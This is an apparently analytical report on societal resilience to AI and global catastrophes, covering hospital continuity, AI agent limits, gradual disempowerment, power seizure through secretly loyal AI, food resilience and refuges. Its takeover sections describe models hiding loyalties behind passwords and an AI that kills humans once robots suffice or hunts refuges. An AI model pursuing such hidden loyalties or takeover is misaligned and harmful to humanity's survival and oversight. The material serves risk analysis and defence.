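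The first factor is physically reasonable. If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour and filters clean it another six times, the concentration of virus falls to about a quarter. In a room of 60 cubic metres, that takes one large portable filter or a few small ones. At an assumed $300 a room, a hospital could equip 300 rooms for $90,000, plus electricity and replacement filters. But partial coverage is much less effective. If half of all infections happen in places that get clean air, total infections fall by a factor of only 1.6. A disease like the first strain of COVID-19, in which each case led to about three more, would still spread, because each case would lead to 1.9 more.

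Protective equipment is quicker to hand out. Under US workplace rules, a well-fitted half-mask respirator is expected to cut the airborne contaminants its wearer breathes in to a tenth. At an assumed $40 each, reusable ones for 2,000 hospital staff would cost $80,000. Everyone will want them during an outbreak, so the hospital has to buy them beforehand. It also has to test that they fit.

Fast vaccines work best together with measures that slow transmission, such as clean air and masks. If a vaccine takes 100 days and cases double every five days, they double 20 times before anyone gets a dose, which in theory is a million-fold increase. If clean air and masks stretch the doubling time to 25 days, cases grow 16-fold. Governments can save more time by paying manufacturers to keep factories ready between epidemics, which costs money every year whether or not an epidemic comes.

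### Which scenarios these defences cover

| Scenario | Where the defences help | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Escape incident | Patched and isolated equipment leaves agents fewer places to go | Agents use stolen passwords or flaws that nobody else has found |
| Misuse catastrophe | Most measures help, since human attackers have limited time and skill | The attack comes before the patches, or the disease doesn't spread through the air |
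| AI takeover | Manual controls let people keep working during a shutdown | The AI runs the defences or finds a method that nobody prepared for |
| Domination by one actor | Locally run defences make other people harder to coerce | Everyone's defences depend on the dominant company's AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Regular practice preserves some human skills | There is no attack to repel, and managers cut the skilled staff to save money |

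The measures help most against misuse, where even incomplete defences save lives. But a measure that protects against misuse can increase other risks. Relying on one company's AI to patch everything quickly would help against criminals but leave every customer exposed if the AI were misaligned or the company abused its position. Using two suppliers costs more, but it would reduce that exposure and help if one of them had to shut its model down.

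### A continuity plan for a regional hospital

A hypothetical regional hospital has 300 beds and 2,000 staff, and it buys AI but doesn't build it. Its managers would start with what patients can't do without. The times below are rough assumptions that the hospital's doctors and engineers should correct.

| Essential function | Longest safe interruption | Offline fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Minutes | Battery-powered monitors, hand-operated ventilation bags, extra nurses |
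| Emergency surgery and births | Under an hour | Equipment that works without the network, paper records |
| Medicines and blood | 1 hour | Drug and allergy lists printed every six hours, physical keys to the cabinets |
| Urgent laboratory tests | 2 hours | Machines that work on their own, runners to carry results |
| Dialysis | 1 day | A written agreement with another hospital |
| Routine appointments and billing | 1 week | Postpone them |

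The fallback has to last until the hospital can restore its computers. Copying 50 terabytes of records from a backup at one gigabit per second takes 4.6 days, and checking that the copy is clean takes more time. A generator that burns 200 litres an hour would empty a 20,000-litre tank in just over four days. Reducing the load enough to cut fuel use by 40% would extend that to nearly seven days. If the laboratory can do only 250 of its usual 1,000 tests a day using paper records, doctors should agree beforehand which ones to drop. A hospital can't organise food and shelter for a much longer collapse alone.

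Staff also need a way to check messages, since AI can imitate a manager's voice. Each department would keep a printed list of telephone numbers and a few radios. Anyone who receives an unusual order by phone, such as one to switch off a system or change a standard dose, would call back on the printed number or send someone to check. The hospital would also exchange printed contact details with the ambulance service, the water company and its nearest neighbours.

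The hospital would limit what AI agents can do, whoever supplies them:

- An agent can read only the records it needs for its task, and its access expires at the end of the shift.
- It can suggest a prescription or a change to a device, but a named member of staff has to make it.
- No agent has access to both the open internet and medical equipment.
- Records of what it did go to a separate machine that it can't reach.
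- The nurse or engineer on duty can disconnect it without asking the supplier.

Old equipment needs similar separation. In a vendor's survey, 28% of healthcare organisations used medical devices that their makers no longer supported, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain*. The hospital would put such devices on a network with no route to email or the internet. It would also cut a standard 30-day patching deadline to five days for flaws that attackers are already using, and disconnect anything it couldn't patch in time. The engineer on duty would have permission to do this before any official graded the incident on the national severity scale.

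The hospital would rehearse all this four times a year, at least once at night. In each drill, one department works without its computers for three hours, while the real systems stay ready in case a patient is in danger. Observers time specific jobs, such as getting an urgent blood result to a surgeon or finding a patient's allergies. If 200 people take part at an average cost of $50 an hour, each drill costs $30,000 and the four cost $120,000 a year. The hospital should also restore a backup onto spare machines once a year, because an untested backup may be incomplete or contain the attacker's software.

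## Keeping people in charge after superintelligence arrives

The hospital's drills would help patients survive an attack. In two of the five planning scenarios, domination by one actor and gradual disempowerment, the main problem may instead be that people have no say in what happens to them, though they could be alive, healthy and even rich.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and every realistic way of getting it back. Formal authority isn't enough, because a parliament might go on passing budgets long after its members had stopped understanding the AI systems that drew them up. A country therefore has to protect both people's influence and their means of recovering it.

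### Why states and companies serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that elections and consumer choice are only part of what makes institutions serve the public. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions can't function without human labour and thought.
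3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Markets and politics already reward some things that hurt people, such as addictive products. AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying against the laws that protect them.
6. If all these institutions drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

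The state needs its people's labour, so a general strike can paralyse it. It needs their taxes, so it has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and employed. It also needs the consent of at least the soldiers and police who would have to put down a revolt. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI did the work, AI companies paid the taxes and drones patrolled the streets, a government could neglect its citizens with little consequence to itself.

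This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. It could also begin well before superintelligence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. For example, a newspaper whose editors mostly accept AI drafts might outsell one whose staff write everything, even if its articles no longer quite express what the editors believe.

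*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares the result to a rentier state, whose government lives off oil or other resources instead of its citizens' work. It overstates the problem by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence that a government can share its wealth and still give people little political power. Norway fits the theory poorly because it found oil and stayed a democracy, but it had strong institutions before the oil, and its government still relies on people to work and pay taxes. Its example suggests settling citizens' rights before the new money arrives, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs workers.

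### Whether people would notice and resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios each loss leads to the next without meaningful opposition from society. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that serious conflict could break out before AI has changed very much, which he calls a "social singularity".

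Events in late 2026 partly support him. Common Dreams reports a march in London against human extinction from AI and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Even Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. But these campaigners mostly fear a sudden catastrophe, and few people will march over gradual changes, such as an insurer no longer having staff review claims. Resistance also has to come early, because strikes and boycotts work only while somebody needs the strikers' labour or the customers' money.

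*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may not feel that they are losing control. They judge their culture by values they learned from it, so if AI-made entertainment and advice slowly change what they want, the change will feel like their own. This is possible but very hard to test, since any contented population could count as evidence for it. The argument is also less convincing for jobs and wages, because people notice at once when they lose them.

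Another reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people without jobs could live off shares in AI companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems run and humans own. To the objection that these would hasten disempowerment, it replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner would not willingly let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. Human ownership is a real safeguard, but it is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. If the state doesn't need shareholders for anything else, they depend on its goodwill. Most people also own few shares.

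Well-aligned AI would not necessarily solve the problem either. A company's AI might warn its managers that automating the next department will leave the town without work. The managers might believe it and automate anyway, because their competitors will. Jedlička is probably right that the loss of human control would be neither smooth nor quiet. But people would still have limited time to reverse it, because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, their ability to do so shrinks with each step.

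### How a small group could seize a state

Domination by one actor could come much faster. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers to help, or at least to stand aside. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could do the work of all these people, and described three ways in which a small group might exploit that:

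- Open loyalty to one leader. A president who already commands the armed forces replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys him personally.
- Secret loyalty. Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. The army and the ministries then buy it, and the model passes the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build.
- Exclusive access. A few people in a company or government project control AI far ahead of everyone else's, and use it to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons.

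In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to arrive before the danger of AI takeover. An AI too weak to seize a country by itself might do so with help from people who already hold some power. If those people succeed, nobody can later use a wiser AI to restore the balance of power, because they will control that AI too. They could also lose control themselves, since a misaligned AI might keep the power it had seized for them.

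The first group of safeguards covers AI in the armed forces and government. The law can require these systems to take orders from an office, within its legal limits, and never from a named person. It can also require several officials to approve any change to the systems' instructions. Governments can also buy from several suppliers, but this helps only if they divide the work carefully. Suppose a government has three suppliers, and a plotter has an independent 10% chance of having corrupted each one. If he needs all three to take the capital, his chance is 0.1%. If any one is enough, his chance is about 27%, compared with 10% if there were only one supplier. Suppliers that all build on the same underlying model shouldn't count as separate.

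Developers need shared oversight too, so that no executive or minister can use the most capable models without others knowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could look for hidden loyalties as well as misalignment. Testing the finished model might not reveal a hidden loyalty, because the model could behave normally until it receives a password. Evaluators would also need the training data and a record of who changed that data, with the record stored where the company's managers can't edit it.

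The third safeguard is AI that refuses unlawful orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to replace human operators because AI is faster and potentially cheaper. It points out that avoiding nuclear war has depended on human control, and asks whether military AI can allow the kind of disobedience that people have shown. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. They ask how sure it must be that an order violates the Constitution before it refuses.

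An AI that refused orders at the slightest doubt about their legality would be useless in a war, but if it refused only when certain, it would follow illegal orders whenever a president's lawyers could make a plausible case for them. One compromise is for the AI to decline an order that seems illegal, refer it to a court or a second official, and take no other action. People could still carry out the order themselves if enough of them were willing, so the final decision would stay with humans, as it would not if the AI arrested the president. This compromise doesn't help against a government that can train its own version of the AI without the refusals, so control over training matters as much as the rule for refusing.

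### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities to solve problems other than alignment will disappear before superintelligence can help. Some people think that only alignment is worth working on now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For example, searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster.

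Early rules tend to last. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in almost 60 years, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027. Rules for autonomous weapons could likewise determine how many drones countries build later. Other measures are slow to take effect. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their jobs for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office. AI researchers have leverage because they can choose their employer, and they could refuse as a group to work for anyone who crosses agreed red lines. They will lose most of that leverage once AI does their research. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument on a larger scale.

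The last kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They say a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of getting everything.

To see why, suppose each country values a share x of the world's power and resources at √x, so that four times as much is only twice as good. America has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%. Without a deal, the race is worth 0.80 to America and 0.20 to China. If they agree to an 80–20 split whoever wins, America gets √0.8, or 0.89, and China gets √0.2, or 0.45, so both are better off. But once America has won, keeping everything is worth 1.00 to it, while honouring the deal is worth only 0.89.

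In fact, this particular deal dies before the race ends:

| America's chance of winning | Least that China would accept | Most that America would offer China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

By the time America is 95% sure of winning, it will no longer offer 20%. The calculation also depends on leaders valuing each additional share of the world less than the last. A leader who thinks that twice as much power is exactly twice as good gains nothing from the deal, and one who considers the other system evil may refuse any split. The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very difficult, and hope that AI might help. Until it does, the likely loser should insist on things the winner can't later take away.

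The same reasoning is more promising within a country, where courts and other institutions already exist to enforce a bargain. Almost every American might now support a rule against any small group taking over the government. Once it is clear who could do so, those people will oppose the rule and have more power to block it.

### What it costs to keep people in the loop

Suppose an insurance company uses AI to process a million claims a year at $1 each, and pays another $10 per claim for a person to review the decision. Reviewers catch a serious mistake in one claim in 200, and each of those mistakes would have cost the company $1,000. Review therefore saves an average of $5 a claim but costs $10, so the company is $5 million a year worse off than a rival without reviewers.

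A liability law could correct this. If each mistake also does $2,000 of harm to a customer, and the company has to pay for that too, reviewing saves $15 a claim and is worth doing. But if the AI improves until it makes a serious mistake only once in 1,000 claims, reviewing saves $3, even with full liability. The commercial case for reviewers weakens as the AI improves. Reviewers would still keep some people able to refuse, but customers don't pay the company for that benefit.

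Countries face the same pressure, and faster growth makes it worse. Take two countries with equal economies, one of which keeps people in charge of important decisions and gives up a fifth of its growth rate as a result:

| Growth without human review | Growth with it | Careful country's share of their combined output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% a year | 8% | 41% |
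| 30% a year | 24% | 28% |

At today's growth rates, the careful country would hardly fall behind, but at 30% growth its rival would end up more than two and a half times its size. The careful country's people wouldn't be poor, since it would still be about 74 times richer than when it started. It would, however, have difficulty resisting a neighbour that could outspend it on weapons, or persuading its own companies not to move there.

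### What one country can do alone

Kulveit and colleagues think a country acting alone is likely to lose out to others that delegate more to AI, which is a good reason to start with measures that reduce growth only slightly.

Sharing income from AI changes who gets the money and need not slow down the AI that earns it. But a payment gives people little security if politicians can cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money. Alaskans could at least vote against him. Shares in each citizen's own name would be harder to take away, particularly if people couldn't sell them cheaply in a bad year.

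*Position* proposes that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, while they still have an incentive to look after their people. The tax would raise a lot of money, but a government that relied on it would be even more like a rentier state. To avoid this, governments could pay the revenue directly to citizens and tax part of it back, as some economists have proposed for oil countries, so that they still have to ask citizens for money. Countries that only import AI would collect less, because the AI companies' profits arise elsewhere.

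Keeping human authority over key offices puts a country at little disadvantage in some areas and a serious one in others. A court that takes a week longer to reach a verdict does the economy little harm, so a country can keep human judges whatever its rivals do. It can also keep people in charge of running elections and of altering or switching off the government's AI. A missile defence that waits for a person, however, may lose the battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country insist on human control in its adversaries' forces, since everyone is safer if people can still refuse to fire. The November statement by Trump and Xi about human involvement in major military operations is a step in that direction, but neither country can check whether the other complies.

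An official who approves whatever the AI recommends is in charge in name only. Someone who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A government can test whether an official is really reviewing the recommendations by including some wrong ones and counting how many the official rejects. An official who rejects hardly any of them needs fewer cases or better training.

Keeping a delegation to AI reversible mostly means keeping enough people who can do the work. If a tax office with 10,000 staff hands its cases to AI and stops hiring, and 8% of the staff leave each year, about 4,300 will remain after ten years and 1,900 after twenty. If the office instead keeps 1,000 people processing a tenth of the cases by hand, and each can train two recruits a year who can then train others, the office could have 9,000 trained staff within two years.

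The law could also give every major delegation an expiry date, after which the work returns to people unless the legislature votes to renew it. Legislators would need advice on that vote from people who don't rely on the system under review. A country could agree in advance that a warning sign, such as taxes on wages falling below half of government revenue, would trigger a public review of all delegations. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar trigger for the start of very rapid AI progress, the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

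## Refuges, food supplies and stored knowledge

Citizens' shares, human judges and expiry dates all depend on a functioning society. If a catastrophe killed a large part of humanity or stopped industry worldwide, survivors would first need food and later the means to rebuild. Preparing for these needs lowers p3, the chance in the three-layer formula that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

### What a refuge must provide

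A refuge is a place where a group can survive a global catastrophe and later rebuild. That is a harder job than a bunker's, whose occupants only have to outlast the attack. A refuge needs isolation, both from the danger and from desperate people outside. It needs food, water and energy for as long as the surface is unsafe, and people who can have children, farm, treat the sick and repair machines. Planners have overlooked even the basics. The US government first built its Mount Weather bunker for men only, according to Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*

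Some of the proposals that Beckstead reviews would house as few as 100 people, since the first settlers of the Americas and of Polynesia may have numbered fewer than that. A refuge that small might save the species but could not save industrial civilisation, because a group of 100 growing by 1% a year would need over 900 years to reach a million people and about 1,800 to reach today's eight billion.

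Several kinds of place already do part of the job:

| Place | People | How long they could hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | Roughly the whole population | 4.5 months of food |
| US nuclear submarines (59 in 2014) | Over 100 each | More than 90 days under water |
| Private shelters from one American company | 8–200 adults each | 6 months to 5 years, by the company's account |
| Largely uncontacted peoples | More than 100 groups | Indefinitely, if their land stays habitable |

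Beckstead argues that a purpose-built refuge is worth having only if a global catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Even an all-out nuclear war would probably not kill most people outright, and the survivors would include many farmers and others with useful skills. A refuge would add very little to their number. He finds refuges most promising where isolation or organisation is scarce. After a terrible pandemic, for example, a group with food, tools and skills in one place might achieve more than the same number of scattered survivors. Even so, he guesses that biosecurity, general stockpiles and tests of emergency food production would do more good.

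*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) is more hopeful. It considers underground refuges that need nothing from the surface, make food chemically, and pipe waste heat into groundwater or ice. Such a refuge might outlast the poisoning of the surface, but its occupants would depend on machines they could repair only with what they had brought.

### Island states and sealed shelters

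An island country already has farms, hospitals, a government and a large population. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island countries. They considered only sovereign states with more than 250,000 people and no land border or bridge to another country, then scored each from 0 to 1 on its population, location, resources, politics and society. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64, as ScienceAlert reported. A later version with more factors kept the same order but lowered New Zealand to 0.64 and Iceland to 0.58, according to *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*.

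The scores depend on how much weight each factor gets, and the 2020 ranking left out how fast a country could close its borders. Boyd and Wilson also ask whether a smaller island such as Tasmania would make a better refuge, and whether its inhabitants would want the role. COVID-19 partly tested whether refuges can work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia. Neither is an island nation, but both were strongly motivated to keep the virus out and largely did so for two years. China then struggled to contain Omicron and Western Australia decided to reopen, so a refuge that works for two years may not last ten.

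Closed borders would not be enough to protect people from some engineered organisms. For a pathogen that persists in the environment, RAND has considered fully enclosed suits and shelters that pump in filtered air so that any leak blows outwards. The most extreme example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. *Last Line of Defense* proposes an inflated plastic "bubble" with several high-grade filters in a row, and estimates that materials could cost less than $10,000 per person per year at scale. At that price, sheltering 1,000 people would cost less than $10 million a year, before labour.

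Sheltering people from mirror bacteria is the easier part of keeping them alive. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* recommends drawing water from old aquifers, which surface contamination can take over a century to reach. A commenter on *Last Line of Defense* objects that mirror bacteria would mainly threaten the ecosystems people depend on for food, which a shelter does not protect. The proposal treats shelters as a way to keep people alive while others work out how to make the outside safe again.

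### Feeding people without sunlight, trade or electricity

More people could die of hunger after a catastrophe than in the catastrophe itself. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war may rise above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that staple crop production could fall by about 90% in the worst year. The world stores enough food for around six months. If farms and factories could still meet a share f of everyone's needs, stocks would last 6 ÷ (1 − f) months, or a year if they met half. New food sources have to start producing before stocks run out.

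The quickest source is food that people already grow. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% go to biofuels and other uses. In a severe nuclear winter, redirecting those crops, rationing, managing stocks well and wasting less could raise the food supply from 15% of what humanity needs to 51%. The rest would have to come from other sources:

| Source | What it might supply | Estimated cost | What nobody has tested |
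|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed on ropes | 45% of world calorie needs within a year | At most $0.50 per dry kilogram for the first 10% of needs | Making enough rope; drying on this scale |
| Simple plastic greenhouses | About 30% after the first year | Varies with local materials | Mass construction; crop growth in dim light |
| Sugar from wood and crop waste | All calorie needs, if it used the world's entire supply | $0.43–0.91 per person per day | Converting paper mills in a hurry |
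| Protein from bacteria fed on natural gas | Nearly three times calorie needs, if it used all the gas | $1.65–2.81 per person per day | Building plants around the clock |
| Mussels, oysters and other bivalves | About 7% from coastlines | $2.50–10.00 per person per day | Yields after plankton decline |

The daily costs cover all of a person's calories, so feeding a billion people on wood sugar for a year would cost roughly $160–330 billion. They would also need protein, fats and vitamins. Untreated seaweed contains too much iodine to be anyone's main food. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* argues that a mix of these foods could make an adequate diet, but cites earlier work warning that the poorest people might not be able to get it.

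If electricity and industry failed but the sun still shone, the loss of artificial fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery would cut yields by an estimated 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for maize. Using all crops as human food would raise the calories available by about 70%. If both estimates held everywhere, people would still have between 88% and 110% of today's food calories (0.52 × 1.7 and 0.65 × 1.7). Moving the food to cities without fuel, refrigeration or working payments would be harder than growing it. If the sun dimmed as well, people would have to rely on simpler ways of producing food, since factories that make food from gas need industry.

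Losing trade might be as deadly as losing sunlight. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that if all food trade stopped in a severe nuclear winter, famine would affect 32–85% of the world's population even with several of the new foods. Jehn (2024) finds that the food trade copes well with small shocks but badly with large ones. Even New Zealand, a leading refuge, would have to change what it grows. Its present frost-resistant crops could supply 74% of its people's dietary energy in a war without nuclear winter but only 29% in a severe nuclear winter, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. Growing wheat and carrots on up to 38% of its cropland could provide a reduced diet.

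Most of these figures come from models. Three of the four researchers behind the review work for ALLFED, a charity that promotes resilient foods and helped fund the review. They acknowledge that much remains unknown, including whether cooperation would collapse regardless of how well people had prepared. Small trials would resolve some of the uncertainty, such as converting one paper mill, building one gas-to-protein plant at emergency speed, or asking farmers to switch to an unfamiliar crop within a season. Governments could also let fuel companies stop blending biofuels when food runs short. The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people, so a change in the law would create a large food reserve without new warehouses.

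*Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* warns against trying to maximise food resilience, because countries also need money to prevent catastrophes.

### Knowledge and tools for rebuilding

The whole English Wikipedia, with pictures, takes up roughly 100 gigabytes and fits on an inexpensive memory card. Using it after a collapse would be harder, because the card needs a working computer and an article on steelmaking rarely explains how to build a furnace from scrap. Survivors would get more from illustrated, printed manuals in local languages that cover tasks such as purifying water, saving seed, setting bones and repairing a pump.

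The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks most books, even good ones, would have little practical use for a group of a hundred people. A group that small can't run an industrial society or keep modern machines working for long, and perhaps can't sustain farming. Hanson would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they already use. Beckstead replies that many such people would survive elsewhere, and that most catastrophes would leave houses, mines and farmland intact, so a larger group of survivors could salvage metal and machines instead of starting over.

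What is worth storing therefore depends on how many people survive. A few thousand would need seeds, hand tools and someone who has used them, while a few million could use designs for small generators, lathes and fertiliser plants. *Population after a catastrophe*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes only that industry might restart in one region. García Martínez and colleagues suggest that governments write a "reverse roadmap" for temporarily returning to older ways of farming and supplying water and energy. They also want research on shortwave radio networks, engines that run on gas from wood, and crops such as peas and beans that add nitrogen to the soil.

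The seed vault in Norway's Svalbard archipelago shows that a remote store can work. In 2015, plant scientists withdrew seeds from it to replace a collection near Aleppo that they could no longer use because of the Syrian war. They still had planes, laboratories and fields elsewhere, which survivors of a global collapse might lack. It would be wise to keep many small collections close to farmland, and to pay people to grow from them every year so that the skills survive too.

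### Which catastrophes leave something to rebuild

| Scenario | Refuges and islands | Food plans and stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Escape incident | Unnecessary, since people can stop the agents | Useful if a long shutdown interrupts supplies |
| Misuse catastrophe: engineered disease | Valuable if borders or shelters close in time | Keep people alive while few can work |
| Misuse catastrophe: infrastructure collapse | Of little use, since most people survive the first blow | The main protection against famine |
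| War over AI | Remote southern islands may escape the bombs and the worst cold | Largely decide how many people starve |
| AI takeover | Probably useless, with the exceptions below | The same |
| Domination by one actor | Weak, because a ruler can besiege a refuge or wait | Growing its own food makes a country harder to blackmail |
| Gradual disempowerment | No use | Practised skills make it easier to reverse |

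*No Place to Hide* finds that isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation help in many disasters but can conflict. It doesn't consider AI takeover, so a high score for a country is no evidence that its people could survive one.

### Hiding from a hostile superintelligence

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) judged extinction much less likely than a lesser catastrophe for every global risk it knew of, except possibly advanced AI. Beckstead puts runaway AI in his "overkill" category, alongside alien invasion, because an enemy that powerful would probably have little trouble killing any survivors.

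The longer an AI searches for refuges, the less likely they are to stay hidden. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of finding any given refuge. A single refuge then has a 12% chance of staying hidden for 20 years. With 100 refuges that the AI must find separately, at least one will almost certainly last that long, but the chance that any remain hidden after a century is only about 0.3%. The refuges might also share a giveaway, such as waste heat, orders for air filters, or plans on a builder's computer that the AI read before anyone moved in. People also can't rebuild while staying hidden, because open fields, smoke and radio signals would reveal them.

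An AI might also make the Earth uninhabitable without searching for survivors. The machines in Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios displace farms, ignore pollution that is toxic only to living things, and in one scenario harvest the biosphere, including humans, for materials and fuel. Waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If machines running on nuclear energy used 600 times as much, their waste heat would add about 23 watts to each square metre of the Earth's surface, which might warm the planet by nearly 20°C. A machine economy that started at today's power use and doubled it every year would reach that level in just over nine years.

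The first of two plausible exceptions is an AI that is indifferent to small groups. If it attacks only people who could threaten it, an isolated tribe might be safer than executives in a bunker with a satellite link. But the survivors would live only as long as they stayed harmless, and if they rebuilt industry, they could one day build a rival AI. The AI's indifference also wouldn't protect them from the heat.

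The other case is an AI that stops before it has killed everyone. Power stations and chip factories still need human workers. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, the AI systems wait until robots can run the whole economy before killing the last humans. An AI that expected to be shut down soon, or planned badly, might release a pathogen earlier. The grid would then fail for lack of staff, the data centres would run out of generator fuel, and the AI would stop. It might also stop because it had obtained its reward. Sealed shelters, seeds and manuals would help most in this case, because survivors would face a pandemic and an infrastructure collapse together.

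The value of preparation depends on how likely such a blunder is. If 5% of takeovers ended this way, and preparation raised the chance of recovery in those cases from 60% to 80%, it would save humanity in one takeover out of a hundred. The AI would have to be capable of killing billions of people yet fail to secure its own electricity supply. That is possible for a rushed system or one with uneven abilities, but much less likely for a superintelligence. This possibility supports spending a little more on preparations that already make sense for war and disease, but not building refuges specifically to survive AI.

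### What a household can do

According to CNA's *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026), the US government treated protecting civilians at home as central to national security during the early Cold War. Official advice today is more modest. The US government's Ready campaign recommends a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day and non-perishable food for several days, plus a torch, a first-aid kit, necessary medicines and a battery or hand-cranked radio. Sweden asks residents to be able to manage for a week.

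A household that can afford it could aim to store two weeks of supplies. For each person, that means about 53 litres of water and roughly 8 kilograms of rice or its equivalent, ideally with tinned food that needs no cooking. The household should also keep some cash and paper copies of important documents, and agree on a question for checking that a relative's voice on the phone is real.

In many emergencies, it is best to stay put. The University of Virginia's *Community Shielding* notes that people who flee after a biological attack may end up trapped and exposed on crowded roads. For a passing cloud of toxic gas, the simplest safe room is a tightly closed one with no ventilation, according to a US government guide, *CBR Threat Protection* (2020). It costs little but protects only for a limited time, because outside air leaks in and carbon dioxide builds up. Four people resting in a perfectly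 sealed room of 30 cubic metres would raise the carbon dioxide to nearly 2% in eight hours, enough to give some of them headaches.

Private supplies run out quickly in a larger catastrophe. A year's rice for one person weighs about 210 kilograms, which a house could hold, but a year's water weighs nearly 1.4 tonnes, so a family without a well depends on public water however much food it has. Stored food also won't stop a war, a determined gang or a superintelligence. It is mainly useful in shorter crises, when it leaves more help for others. In a city of a million people, if half the residents could feed themselves for two weeks, relief workers would have to deliver about 300 tonnes less food each day during that time.
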